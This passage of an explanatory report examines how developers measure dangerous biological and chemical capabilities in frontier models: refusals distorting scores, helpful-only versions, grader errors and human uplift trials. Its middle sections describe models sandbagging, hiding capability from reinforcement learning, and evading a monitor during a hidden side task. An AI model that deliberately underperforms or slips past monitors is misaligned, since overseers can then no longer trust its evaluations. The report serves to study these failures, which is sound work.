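|---|---|---|---|
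| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and loses a further share *r* by refusing, its score with every question answered must lie between *a* and *a* + *r*. Astra's scores on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 lost to refusals or deliberately partial answers, and 6 plain mistakes, so it could have got anywhere from 38 to 54 right if it had fully answered every question. Excluding the 16, as SecureBio does on its tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86.4%. Both this score and the upper bound of 54 out of 60 (90.00%) are above the threshold for High, while the unadjusted score of 38 out of 60 (63.3%) is well below it.

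GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as Astra but refuses less, so it provides a rare check on these numbers. Its two scores, 78.3% and 85.0%, appear to come from the same test. If the runs are comparable, the model's real score lies between those figures, so Astra's 90.00% was at least five points too high. The real score could still fall on either side of the 80% mark.

Because refusals count as correct, better refusal training raises the score, and a model that refused everything would get 100%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to the model's safety training.

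The method is most useful when the adjusted score still falls short, as it does on ProtocolQA. Astra scores only 45.37% even with every detected refusal counted as correct, so those refusals can't explain the shortfall. But an evasive answer that OpenAI's refusal detector missed would still be counted as wrong.

Testing a helpful-only version, which almost never refuses, would have replaced each of these ranges with a single number. OpenAI commits to such tests in its Preparedness Framework and had a helpful-only version of Astra, but Astra's system card gives no helpful-only scores for the High tests. The omission probably made little difference because OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High anyway, but it would matter much more for a model that OpenAI wanted to place below High.

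### Helpful-only scores for the Critical threshold

For the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats and fully automated work, OpenAI does report helpful-only results on most of its tests, which ask for predictions about unpublished experiments. On a test about mutations in a human protein, the version with refusals scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the mark of 0.60. On a test about how animal viruses enter cells, the version with refusals scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the mark of 0.75. The helpful-only version also did slightly better at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, but neither version scored close to the mark.

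The helpful-only version scored slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one. These differences look more like ordinary variation between versions than the effect of removing refusals. OpenAI used the higher of the two scores for the human protein test, which is sensible when each version may underperform for different reasons.

OpenAI also has a test from Dyno Therapeutics on the same kind of virus shell. It gave its model, Astra, 5,000 labelled examples, a Python environment and web search. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 and so counts against Critical capability. Anthropic's threshold was only to beat ESM-2, and a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's task, so Astra would have passed easily by that standard. The two companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic supplied different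 data and used a different measure. But what OpenAI calls "below the threshold" and what Anthropic calls "notable capability" may be much the same level of skill.

SecureBio tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's biology filters off. It ran its knowledge tests on a version with refusals and excluded the questions the model refused. That version scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as Mythos 5.1. SecureBio used the helpful-only version for longer tasks, one of which was to rebuild biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra's rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

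### How the developers compare

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes training its model further in biology for any of these tests. The table compares the rest of their methods.

| Tests | Version tested | Tools | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, human testing | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Web search and research tools | How Anthropic made the snapshot helpful-only |
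| Anthropic, automated CB-1 | Helpful-only for several scores | Agent tools for the long virology tasks | Which scores came from which version |
| Anthropic, automated CB-2 | Final Mythos 5.1 | Graphics processor and scientific software | Exact average scores, which appear only in charts |
| OpenAI, High | Version with refusals, scored two ways | None mentioned | Helpful-only scores |
| OpenAI, Critical | With refusals and, on most tests, helpful-only | Python on several tests, with web search or biology models on some | How OpenAI made the helpful-only version |

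All the automated tests in the table are biological. Chemistry gets much less attention. Anthropic had experts question Mythos 5.1 about chemistry. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but one gave it zero for usefulness.

Google's tests cover a wider range of subjects. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records that Google's have included nuclear and radiological capabilities as well as biological and chemical ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Refusal training is a mitigation, so a score lowered by refusals can't show that a model is below such a threshold.

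Google's method is harder to assess than its definition. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers CBRN risks, and the company's *Frontier Safety* page still listed it among its safety reports after an April 2026 update to the framework. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro briefly and often withheld the results, and finds several instances of this in Anthropic's much longer document too.

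xAI has taken a simpler approach. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it ran every evaluation on a near-final version of the model it was about to release, and it trains that model to refuse requests that would help someone develop CBRN weapons. That may be adequate for harmless multiple-choice questions, but on anything closer to a real request it would mostly measure refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a newer assessment of CBRN capability. Grok 4.20 refused most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so a capability score for it means little unless readers know whether refusals were on.

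Epoch AI finds that developers are often very opaque about the methods and results of their biological tests. It accepts that they may want to avoid spreading dangerous information but doubts that this fully explains the opacity. Some of the omissions in the table support that doubt. For example, readers need to know which snapshot produced a score of 0.81 to interpret it, and disclosing this would not help anyone build a weapon.

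### Is a helpful-only score the ceiling?

A helpful-only score can understate what a model could achieve. On OpenAI's human protein test, the version with refusals scored higher than the helpful-only version. Removing refusals also doesn't give the model further training in biology, better tools or a more skilful user. OpenAI therefore calls its results for Astra a lower bound.

The missing training could matter a good deal if the developer deliberately left it out. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that the model is weaker in cyber attack and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A helpful-only version of Opus 5 would have the same weakness, since removing refusals can't reveal a skill the model never learned. Someone able to retrain the model could try to add the missing training. However, the virology scores don't show much of a deficit, so any missing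 skill is probably one that this test doesn't measure.

Developers can reply that attackers usually can't retrain a closed model, which is a good argument when the attacker is an ordinary customer. A customer with a jailbreak is trying to get roughly what the helpful-only version provides without refusing, and also has to get past filters and risk a ban. OpenAI also expects that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single jailbreak wouldn't be enough. For such a customer, a helpful-only test with good tools and capable testers may well overestimate the danger.

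The reply fails if someone steals the parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic both guard against this. OpenAI includes insiders and state programmes among the threats it considers in biology, and it now encrypts Astra's saved parameters, mainly because of the model's cyber abilities. A thief could retrain the stolen model just as someone can retrain a downloaded open-weight model, but the stolen model would be far more capable. A group able to steal from a leading AI company might also have the expertise and seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed in its study of gpt-oss.

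It also fails if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers can then change the model's behaviour without holding its parameters. This gives them less access than theft would, since the provider can inspect the training data and test the result, but the helpful-only score no longer covers it.

Finally, a customer can teach a model without training it by putting material in the prompt. On the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an earlier Claude model's attempts and told it to improve on them. The model did better on every measure than it had without the reports. Anthropic also raised the time limit from two hours to 24 and doubled the number of tokens, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement. But an attacker can pay for more time as well. A helpful-only test in which the model starts without earlier work could therefore underestimate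 what a patient customer would get, even one without access to the parameters.

If the attacker is a customer, a developer can largely fix this by giving the helpful-only version the same documents, tools and time that the attacker might have. Testing the risk from theft requires the more expensive experiment that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which combined the removal of refusals with specialist training in biology. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a closed model unless the developer lets them fine-tune it.

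## What can still hide capability after refusals are removed?

A helpful-only model may score badly on a biology test because it is bad at biology. It may also still be holding back on some tasks, or have lost skill when the developer retrained it. The test may have been badly run, or, in principle, the model could be failing on purpose. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and needs other evidence before treating a low score as reassuring.

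### Leftover refusals

Training a model to comply doesn't always remove all of its earlier safety training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes a search for remaining effects of that training in Claude Mythos 5. The company sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including 1,700 biology runs by the helpful-only version. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and separately for anything strange. A researcher then checked the nine that scored above a set level.

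Eight of the nine came from the helpful-only version. In six of those, the model considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In the other two, the task was to get DNA fragments past a synthesis company's screening, and the model's reasoning included an intention not to try too hard at the evasion. (In the ninth, the model declined to use a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was.)

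Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking this hesitation didn't significantly affect its conclusions. One is that it didn't seem to cause refusals or noticeably worse work. The numbers mostly support this. Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, so even if the model had wasted all eight runs, the average score would have fallen by only half a percentage point. The effect on the screening test could be larger, because the clearest hesitation occurred there and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 1,700 runs came from that test.

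Anthropic also argues that the helpful-only model readily points out weaknesses in its own work, so experts questioning it would notice any reluctance and get past it. This argument is less convincing for the newer model, Mythos 5.1, because testers told Anthropic that it dismissed real obstacles until challenged, and that users who didn't know how to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward. Overconfidence is a different fault from reluctance, but testers can't rely on an overconfident model to point out its weak answers.

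The remaining reason is that much of the most important evidence came from harmless tasks, which gave the model no reason to underperform. For Mythos 5, the strongest sign of ability relevant to novel weapons came from an exercise in protecting crops against an engineered disease. Anthropic says it ran this exercise on the final model. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5.1, because the judgement about novel weapons depended heavily on experts who mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

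The developer could get better evidence than any of these arguments by giving the helpful-only and final versions the same harmless biology tasks and checking whether the helpful-only version did worse. Anthropic states in a footnote that it did not compare the two versions of Mythos 5 in this way, though it expected them to be similar. It did compare their behaviour, using about 1,450 automated investigations of each, and found few large differences. The helpful-only version often acknowledged that helping with misuse was inappropriate and then helped anyway. This is reassuring evidence that the model was willing to help, but it is weak evidence about the model's skill.

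For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a model to grade 500 helpful-only biology transcripts, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance or for considering it. If 0.6% of all such transcripts deserved a higher score, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true rate is probably below 0.6%, but this estimate covers only the signs of underperformance, or of considering it, that the grading model could detect.

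### Damage from removing the refusals

The training that removes refusals can also make a model worse at answering questions. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this by asking their Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions that needed written answers. After supervised fine-tuning, answer quality typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Quality fell whether the training examples were harmful or harmless, so the fine-tuning itself was probably the cause, rather than the model's new willingness to comply. Refusal ablation, which needs no training, left quality almost unchanged.

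Multiple-choice scores in biology barely changed, so an evaluator who used only those would have missed the damage. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA after losing its refusals, but GPQA is also multiple-choice. The model's above-expert score on long-form biology questions is better evidence that its written answers hadn't suffered badly.

An evaluator can check for damage by giving the released and modified versions the same harmless questions and grading the written answers. Suppose the released model scores 80% and the modified one 60%, and the modified model scores 45% on dangerous questions. If the damage reduced both scores by the same proportion, an undamaged model would score 45 × 80/60 = 60% on the dangerous questions. That assumption is crude, so the 60% is only a rough estimate, but the evaluator shouldn't present 45% as the most the model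 could do.

Removing refusals in more than one way and keeping the best result is safer than relying on one method. On Llama 8B, for example, refusal ablation produced a much larger safety gap than fine-tuning did. Jailbreaks are another option, but they can make answers less accurate, an effect researchers in 2025 called the "jailbreak tax".

### Sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues got language models to do this selectively, scoring worse on tests of dangerous capability while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. A future model might sandbag without being told to, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to new restrictions on it.

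Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of four snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them. A researcher reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero, and any others that seemed concerning, and found no explicit sandbagging.

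The choice of grader is a weak point. The same system card reports that Sonnet 4.5 is measurably more lenient towards transcripts it attributes to Claude. If leniency turned a score of 1 into a 0, researchers might not have looked at the transcript.

Anthropic also looked for scores that fell during training, which could happen if a model had learned to sandbag partway through. It compared snapshots on about 200 tasks and flagged a task if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. For example, it would flag a task if the earlier snapshot scored above 0.60 in 70% of trials and the later one scored below 0.55 in 70% of trials.

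This rule flagged eight tasks. On three CBRN tasks, the later snapshots had refused more often, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. Two AI research tasks had scores near the maximum and were easy to game. The drop on one cyber task came from a quirk that did not hurt performance when the model had more room for text. The last two were CBRN tasks on which refusals were rare. Anthropic had no clear explanation for these, though a "cursory investigation" suggested harmless variation in behaviour.

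Two unexplained drops in 200 tasks are not alarming, since some tasks had as few as five trials per snapshot. But both were in a subject where sandbagging would matter a lot, so they deserved more than a cursory look. The method would also miss a model that had sandbagged since the earliest snapshot, or one whose growing skill hid the drop.

As a further check, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Opus 4.6 that the company associated with being tested. If the model had been sandbagging because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen. Anthropic saw no evidence of sandbagging, but it ran this check on an ordinary biology benchmark, not on its dangerous-capability tests.

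Anthropic accepts that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected", but thinks current models would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it in their reasoning. This argument is weaker for its newer models, which have more control over what their reasoning contains. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 obeyed instructions restricting its written reasoning 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at this. Readings of Mythos 5.1's internal activity also suggested that it sometimes treated a conversation as a test without mentioning this. None of this shows that the models sandbag, but it does mean that a transcript with no mention of sandbagging is weaker evidence that none occurred.

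*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) reports a blind trial of how well hidden capability can be detected. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models from their behaviour, internal activity or response to training. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden performance either, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did.

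The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting deception, but it matters much less to an evaluator measuring the most a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was sandbagging.

### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

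Training on demonstrations works against sandbagging because it shows the model good answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces itself. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

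If every answer in the group earns the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per group, a model that is right 30% of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers in about 94% of groups. If it is right only once in a thousand attempts, about 0.8% of groups contain a correct answer, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

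A model could hide a capability from reinforcement learning by avoiding good answers during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested this strategy in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained one version of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose wrong answers to the WMDP biology questions and another to choose the shortest answer. Reinforcement learning then raised the first version's accuracy from 25% to over 50%, but the second version didn't improve.

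The first version could pick any of three wrong options, so its answers varied and were presumably sometimes right. The second version's rule was to pick the shortest option, which is the same every time. Even when that option is correct, the group contains no worse answer for training to compare it with. This may not be the whole explanation, because the second version followed its rule only about 80% of the time and must have given some other answers.

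Jang and colleagues then made the experiment more like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. They taught a model with a simulated search tool to use vague search terms whenever a tag in the prompt marked the question as part of an evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary Qwen model improved with and without the tag. The altered model improved without the tag but got worse with it, even though the training rewarded accuracy.

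The ordinary model improved, so the training worked and a broken set-up can't explain the altered model's failure. The altered model also improved when the tag was absent, so it could learn the task. An evaluator who saw only its falling scores on the tagged questions might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on some of their password-locked models, but those models imitated a weaker model rather than following a strategy for avoiding good answers. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss was deliberately underperforming on laboratory troubleshooting, and a lack of skill is much more likely. Still, poor results after reinforcement learning can't rule out hidden ability on their own.

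The altered models were fairly easy to detect. A monitoring model could distinguish them from smaller models that lacked the ability, even when it saw only their final output. Adding random noise to the parameters also exposed them. Noise steadily lowered scores when the model was performing at full ability, but a moderate amount raised them when it was underperforming, probably because the noise disrupted the learned strategy before it destroyed the underlying skill.

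Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden performance. Accuracy on the tagged biology questions rose from 80% to 98% after very little training. On a coding test, examples written by a much smaller model were enough if the researchers kept only the good ones. This is encouraging because Greenblatt and colleagues had found that mediocre demonstrations left some of a model's ability hidden.

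Real sandbagging could be harder to undo than that of the altered models, which reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training that further training could easily reverse. An evaluator may also have no correct demonstrations of a dangerous task. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker, trusted models or from easier tasks, but leave most of this to future work.

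Some current frontier models also reasoned explicitly about avoiding good answers, even without special training, when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they had found that information themselves. But the models were much more capable of this reasoning than inclined to act on it.

### Weak test conditions

A model that is undamaged and no longer refuses can still score badly if the test gives it too little chance to succeed. For example, a test that allows too few attempts can miss tasks the model would solve on a later try, as the cyber tests of gpt-oss showed. Anthropic ran its longer, tool-based tests several times on each snapshot of Opus 4.6 and used the best score from any snapshot in its final assessment.

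Taking the best score makes the result slightly too high. If five snapshots would each average 50% on a 100-question test, the highest score among them will be about 56%. This error is acceptable when estimating the worst case.

Poor prompts can hide much more capability. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 almost never managed this with the standard prompt, but it succeeded 9.2% of the time with one Anthropic had optimised by automated search. Supervised fine-tuning helped less than the optimised prompt and made the model decline the side task more often. The test isn't about biology, but it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always elicit more capability than prompting.

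Anthropic had little confidence in Opus 4.6's result on another sabotage test because it judged that it had elicited the model's ability poorly. Limits on tools and time can also hide capability. Extra time may partly explain why Mythos 5.1 improved on the RNA task.

Errors by an automatic grader can push a score in either direction. Suppose that the grader rejects a share *f* of correct answers and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured score *m* will be

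*m* = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *g*

Specialists can estimate *f* and *g* by marking a sample of answers by hand, and the evaluator can then calculate *a* = (*m* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*). With a measured score of 50%, an *f* of 20% and a *g* of 5%, the true accuracy would be 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. The correction won't work if the grader can't tell good answers from bad ones at all, which is close to Anthropic's worry about its DNA screening test.

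### Refusal, wrong answer or broken run?

Automatic scoring usually gives a failed attempt no credit, whatever the cause. To find the cause, someone has to read the transcripts, or at least a good sample of them.

| Cause | What the transcript looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or a filter blocks the request | Repeat with a helpful-only version and no filter |
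| Partial refusal | The answer stays general, or the reasoning mentions limiting the help | Compare with the detail the model gives on a similar harmless task |
| Wrong answer | A full attempt with a specific mistake | Repeat the question and see whether the mistake recurs |
| Broken run | Garbled text, a failed tool call or an answer cut short | Fix the fault and run it again |
| Grader error | A specialist thinks the answer is right, but the grader marked it wrong | Mark a sample by hand |
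| Sandbagging | Often the same as a wrong answer | Train on correct demonstrations and test again |

In one of the 500 helpful-only transcripts from Mythos 5.1, the model made a badly formed tool call, and its output then turned into gibberish. The grading model marked this as strange behaviour, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was deliberate. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken this failure for a gap in the model's knowledge.

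Searching for words associated with refusal isn't enough to sort these cases. It would wrongly flag the six Mythos 5 transcripts in which the model considered refusing but then did the task. It could also miss a long, polite answer that leaves out the key detail.

Sorting the failures can change the result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are correct, 30 are wrong, 12 are refusals and 8 are broken runs. The raw score is 50%. If the evaluator repeats the eight broken runs and five succeed, the score rises to 55%. Dropping the broken runs instead would give 50 out of 92, or 54%. The two scores are close here, but dropping broken runs would be misleading if runs on harder tasks broke more often.

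Counting the 12 refusals as correct, as OpenAI does, gives an upper limit of 67%. The 33 wrong answers are harder to interpret because some may be deliberate (sandbagging). If a few correct demonstrations that don't give away the answers are enough to correct many of them, the original score probably understated what the model could do, whether or not the errors were deliberate.

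## Does a high score mean real help to an attacker?

An evaluator who has removed a model's refusals and ruled out the other causes of a low score has a good estimate of how well the model answers questions. But to make a weapon, an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, do the work by hand and judge whether each stage has gone well. A sceptic can therefore accept that a model beats experts on a test and still doubt that it would bring an amateur much closer to a weapon.

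Simple arithmetic supports doubts that a high score means real help. Suppose a project has four stages and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each, which gives the whole project about a 6% chance of success (0.5⁴). A model that solves one stage completely raises this only to 12.5%. A model that instead raises the chance at every stage to 60% helps about as much, bringing the total to 13%. How much a model adds depends on how much of each stage a person can learn from text, and only trials with people can measure that.

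### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled a longer piece of virology work. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

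Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The trial gives little reason to rule out a benefit either. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with a large loss or a large gain.

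The team also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.3 for the whole core sequence, so the estimated gain didn't build up across its three tasks as it did in the four-stage example.

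The models seem to have helped people get started. The model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. On one basic task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

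### Why good answers didn't lead to more success

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use technical language. A novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, participants needed very specific materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The model group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but ordered the correct materials about as often.

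Some participants also used the models poorly. Everyone had four hours of training with the models before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. A photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. More practice might not have been enough, since heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task the team analysed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description.

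### Were the safeguards on?

The models in the trial ran without the providers' safety classifiers, so those classifiers can't explain the weak result. Hong and colleagues don't mention removing the models' trained refusals or using helpful-only versions. The participants therefore probably used models that still had their refusal training.

Refusals were presumably rare, because the tasks were harmless and resembled ordinary laboratory work. If so, the trial fairly measures what these novices could do with models that rarely refused. Someone using a public product for a real weapons project would have had less help, at least when the safeguards worked. The team recorded the participants' conversations with the models, so counting the refusals could show whether they affected the results.

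Nobody fine-tuned the models or built special tools around them for the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Participants could work on the tasks for only 20 hours a week and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could work longer and study at any time. But the team supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up the laboratory themselves, as an attacker working alone would. The trial's success rates may therefore be too high for such an attacker, even if it underestimates the models' effect.

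The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, paid for part of the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies also helped design and run the trial. These companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, but the team had little room to adjust the result because it registered its main measure before the participants started and its statistical plan before learning who was in which group.

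### Work on a computer and work at a bench

Models have helped novices much more with tasks that need only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. That study had 57 novices, and its models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial. The difference between the two results therefore probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. (A ratio of accuracy on questions isn't directly comparable with a ratio of success rates at the bench.)

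The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could test this on only one task, and none of their participants had much experience. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover attackers with a biology degree, but the trial did not test people with that background.

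### A trial across all four kinds of weapon

Nearly all of this evidence concerns biological risks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It reports a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks in all four domains, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team ran the study with the firm Nemesys Insights. The paper lists no outside funder, so Amazon presumably paid for it. Amazon also appears to have been testing its own model, since it later changed the model's training in response to the results.

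Participants in each domain fell into three groups. One planned with a search engine for a day, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. Another planned with only the search engine, and the third had the model from the start. This let the team measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the advantage of planning with the model from the start over planning without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement from revising an existing plan with the model's help.

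At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed to it. Facilitators had removed phrases that would reveal this. The experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each part and estimated the plan's chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one of these measures showed an improvement that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and covered at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike. They separately tested reliability by comparing the plans' estimated chances of success with the past success rates of real plots of each kind.

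| Domain | Help rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical mark | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Experts rated the model's help about equally good in the chemical and radiological domains, but it produced material uplift only in the radiological domain. This is the clearest evidence that a measure of answer quality can't replace a measure of uplift. In chemistry, people with a search engine may have found much of the same material themselves, or the model's expert-sounding explanations may not have improved people's plans.

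The decision rule is so strict that it could hide real uplift. Its threshold is 10% of the range, which for estimates of success means ten percentage points. A rise from 2% to 11% would therefore not count as material, even though success would be more than five times as likely. A small rise in percentage points can matter a lot for rare and very harmful events, although measures such as accuracy could still have revealed the improvement.

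The radiological finding is also somewhat uncertain. The written results describe a significant technical gain only in plans people made with the model from the start, but the rule also requires a gain in revised plans. An appendix describes the result as "slightly above" the threshold. The historical benchmarks also differ greatly between domains. The radiological benchmark is based on three successes in 42 known plots, and the biological plans, at 7%, would have just reached it. The reliability test doesn't compare people with and without the model, so it can't show uplift by itself.

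The nuclear scenario covered obtaining and moving material but not building a weapon, so its result is not evidence of whether a model could help design one.

### Did that model refuse?

Gupta and colleagues call their model a pre-release version but don't say whether it had refusal training or how often it refused. In every domain, at least 96% of the model-assisted plans involved some technical instruction from the model. But a plan counted if the model gave even one instructive reply, so it could have refused many other requests.

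This matters most for biology, where the experts rated the smallest share of the model's help as expert-level. The model may have known less biology, or biology may have been harder to explain to novices. Strict refusals, which are common in biology, could also explain the result. Counting refusals in each domain would help distinguish these explanations. Without that count, the finding that biology was the least worrying domain applies to this version of the model and may not hold for one that always complies.

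Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of radiological help the study had found, and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This result shows that the safeguards worked on this test, but the model may still have the radiological knowledge.

### Experts and mixed teams

A model that adds little to a novice's work might still help a specialist. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A rating of 4 means the model offered rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer, and no expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

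Nobody in this exercise worked without the model, so the ratings are opinions about its usefulness rather than measurements of uplift. They also depend on what each expert already knows. A model that someone with decades of experience rates a 2 might help a graduate student much more, or less if the student can't spot its mistakes.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. With Frontier Design Group, it paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each team 16 hours to work on defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

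Anthropic and Frontier Design Group conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. They may be right, but five teams are too few to establish it. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if specialists and generalists were equally good, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten. No result in this exercise could therefore have been strong evidence of a difference. It also lacked teams without the model, so nobody knows how large the gap would otherwise have been. (Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model.)

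Even so, the exercise is a useful contrast with the laboratory trial, because these participants had PhDs and an experienced model user beside them, and their task ended with a written plan. One would expect a high benchmark score to turn into useful help under those conditions. In a further exercise with a similar result, Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model and produced plans that raters considered only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information.

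Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a larger team exercise with that model. In that account, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours the teams had. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped teams produce a lot of work quickly, but the graders thought little of that work would succeed. thezvi agrees that the model is below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes these weaknesses.

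### When a trial understates the help

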